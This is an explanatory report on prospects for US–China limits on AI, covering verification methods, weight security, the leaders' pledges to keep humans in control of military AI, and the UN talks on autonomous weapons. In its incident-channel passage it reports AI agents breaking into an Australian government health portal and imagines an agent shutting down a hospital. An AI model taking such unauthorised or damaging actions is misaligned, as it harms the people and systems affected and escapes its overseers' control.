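| Slow connections between groups of chips | That the chips are not training a large model together | No date given, but only minor changes to existing equipment |
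| A sealed monitoring processor beside each chip | That the chip is doing the declared work | Under two years to design and test one version, then time to fit it to existing chips |
| Models that refuse to help break an agreement | That people are not misusing the model | A few years for the models of 2024, perhaps much longer for later ones |
| Most other methods | Various | Years of research |

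Some of the basic technology is still unfinished two years later. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders in industry, government and research what the field most needs to do. Their ten most important tasks include building a tamper-proof module for storing weights and making wider use of confidential computing. In confidential computing, a sealed part of a chip works on data that the computer's owner cannot read. Scher and Thiergart proposed using it to let one country test another's model without seeing its weights, but they doubted that existing chips could withstand attacks by a determined state.

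Scher and Thiergart are fairly hopeful, because inspectors on site can often make up for missing technology. But they assume that both governments badly want an agreement. Their main example also limits only the training of new models. An army could keep using a finished model, and the 16 H100s that the PLA laboratory asked for would have been enough to run one. These methods might therefore delay a model that could design better weapons, but they would not stop anyone from putting an existing model in charge of a drone swarm.

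### Why weight security could help an agreement

Inspectors can check how a model is used only for the copies they know about. Scher and Thiergart therefore suggest keeping a model's weights inside a highly secure, closely monitored data centre. If someone steals a copy, the monitoring no longer shows what the model is being used for. They list protection against theft among the preparations governments need to start early.

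Inspections partly answer the critics who see locked-down labs as a provocation, because a secure site open to agreed inspectors is much less alarming than the sealed project described in "The Manhattan Trap". But the labs are not ready for inspections, because a company at or just below SL3 on RAND's security scale cannot assure anyone that a foreign intelligence service has no copy of its weights. Every inspector it admits is also another insider who might steal them.

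Published models are a bigger obstacle. Nobody can recall Kimi K3 or monitor everyone who runs it. An agreement that depends on knowing where the copies are could cover only unreleased models, so Chinese labs would have to stop publishing their best ones. China would give up a successful commercial strategy, while Anthropic and OpenAI already keep their weights private.

Scher and Thiergart also concede to supporters of denial that Washington might not need an agreement if strict chip controls and very strong security preserved the American lead, because it could then regulate frontier AI by itself, at least for a while. Chip controls would also make verification easier by keeping most of the chips in a few countries. But if the controls left China short of chips, it would probably want more of them in return for letting inspectors in.

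### From the White House to Shenzhen

American and Chinese leaders have begun to discuss limits without waiting for any of this technology. In Lima in November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. KIOS's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024) reported that this was the first time China had said so. Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes* reported that both governments included the point in their written accounts. Xi complained about American export controls at the same meeting, so the dispute over chips did not prevent the agreement.

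Trump and Xi went a little further at the White House in September 2026, setting up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and agreeing to create a channel for telling each other about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' texts, which are nearly identical except that the American one uses Trump's preferred name for AI, "super intelligence". The presidents' own remarks were less alike. Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) quotes Trump as wanting to leave the technology "exactly where it is" and Xi as wanting it "always under human control".

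The incident channel will be of little use if officials don't know what their own companies' AI systems have done. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and that the two governments would then have to agree on which were serious enough to pass on. His example was an AI agent that breaks into computers in the other country. OpenAI's agents broke into an Australian government health portal in June, and Australia's government did not hear of it until September, according to the magazine Information Age.

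Such a channel could still prevent a dangerous mistake. If an American company's AI agent accidentally shut down a Chinese hospital, Beijing might take it for an attack unless Washington could quickly explain. Neither side would have to reveal how its models work. Chris McGuire thinks the September results may be close to the most the relationship allows, but he sees the talks as a way to build some confidence.

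Before the next meeting, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he also expected the two countries to exchange ways of testing models before release. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that he added that they should have "no illusions" about their differences. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day the American limit on rented chips took effect.

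On CNBC the next day, Bessent described the result in three ways that imply very different rules. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him as saying that people should be involved in "any military decisions" AI makes, that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", and that "no major military operation" should start without a person. The broadest rule would require a person to take part in every decision to fire. The narrowest would let a general order an attack and then release a thousand drones to choose their own targets, because a person had launched the operation.

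China described the agreement more vaguely. Its state news agency, Xinhua, reported that Xi told Trump they should work together to "ensure that AI remains under human control" (Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026). That sentence does not mention weapons. Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" and "moderate regulations for safety purposes" (Frudd, *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*, 2026).

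No written statement from the talks contains the point about military decisions, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* noted that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. The Lima promise was narrower, but both sides wrote it down. Bessent's announcement is closer to a shared opinion, and it would not require the Pentagon or the PLA to cancel any project.

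### Two more years in Geneva

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers. All 128 members must agree to any new rules. An expert group had already reached consensus on what an agreement might contain, and campaigners wanted members to spend one year turning those points into a treaty, according to Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026).

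On 29 October 2026, 163 countries voted at the UN General Assembly in favour of negotiating rules. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted against. China, one of nine countries that abstained, says it favours a binding agreement "when conditions have matured", according to a French researcher quoted in Excélsior's *Los países enfrentan el desafío de regular los "robots asesinos"*. The United States proposed spending five years on non-binding guidelines.

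The convention's members met in Geneva in mid-November, and Russia blocked the agenda on the first day. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reported that some delegations would not accept the word "negotiate", so the members settled on "develop". Early on 21 November they gave the expert group two years to draft an agreement and recommend whether it should be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said a binding treaty was still possible, while the Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* quotes a campaigner who called the outcome "pushing the can down the road".

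A treaty could still do some good without solving the inspection problem. The convention's 1995 ban on blinding lasers has no inspectors, and no army is known to have fielded such a weapon since. But armies had little need to blind soldiers permanently. A ban on autonomous drones would be harder to sustain, because they could keep working when the enemy jams their radios, which would help to win battles.

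### Whether China would keep an agreement

In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argue that China wants international limits on AI for two reasons: it intends to cheat, knowing that American courts would make American companies obey, and it is behind in models and chips, so it gains whenever everyone has to slow down. They compare the cheating they expect with Germany's evasion of the Treaty of Versailles and Soviet violations during the Cold War. They consider verification almost impossible because the same model can draft a legal brief and a phishing campaign. They think the United States should instead deny China chips, software and expertise for as long as it can.

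Some agreements would favor China. If both countries stopped at a fixed level of capability, China would reach it about seven months after the United States, and the American lead would be gone. If both halved their speed instead, the difference in capability would stay the same, and China would need 14 months to cover it rather than seven.

The argument also applies better to AI models than to weapons. China makes most of the world's small drones and humanoids, so a limit on autonomous machines would restrict one of its strengths. If Beijing mainly wanted to restrict the United States, it could easily have voted for binding rules in October, but it abstained. The abstention is only weak evidence of its intentions, because American and Russian opposition made a treaty unlikely whatever China did.

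The record on cheating is more mixed than Dodge and Hochberg suggest. The Soviet Union ran a huge secret biological weapons programme in breach of a ban that provided for no routine inspections. But it destroyed more than 1,800 missiles under a 1987 treaty that let American inspectors into its bases. The missile that Washington later called a violation came after those inspections ended in 2001. Inspections seem to have reduced cheating where governments allowed them, though this does not show that China would allow any.

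Denying rivals chips would require much of the same monitoring as a treaty. Dodge and Hochberg want stricter chip controls, but concede that smugglers and cloud customers get round today's. To enforce stricter ones, the United States would have to know where its chips are and who is using them, which treaty inspectors would also have to find out first.

Vaynman and Volpe accept that rivals will be tempted to cheat. They think an agreement can survive if a cheater could keep a secret advantage only briefly and would gain little from it. Anyone who expects AI to improve itself rapidly must doubt that frontier models meet either condition, since a secret lead of a few months might then be decisive. The conditions are easier to meet for drones. An army that secretly let its drones choose their own targets would gain an edge in battle, but its enemies could make the same change about as quickly.
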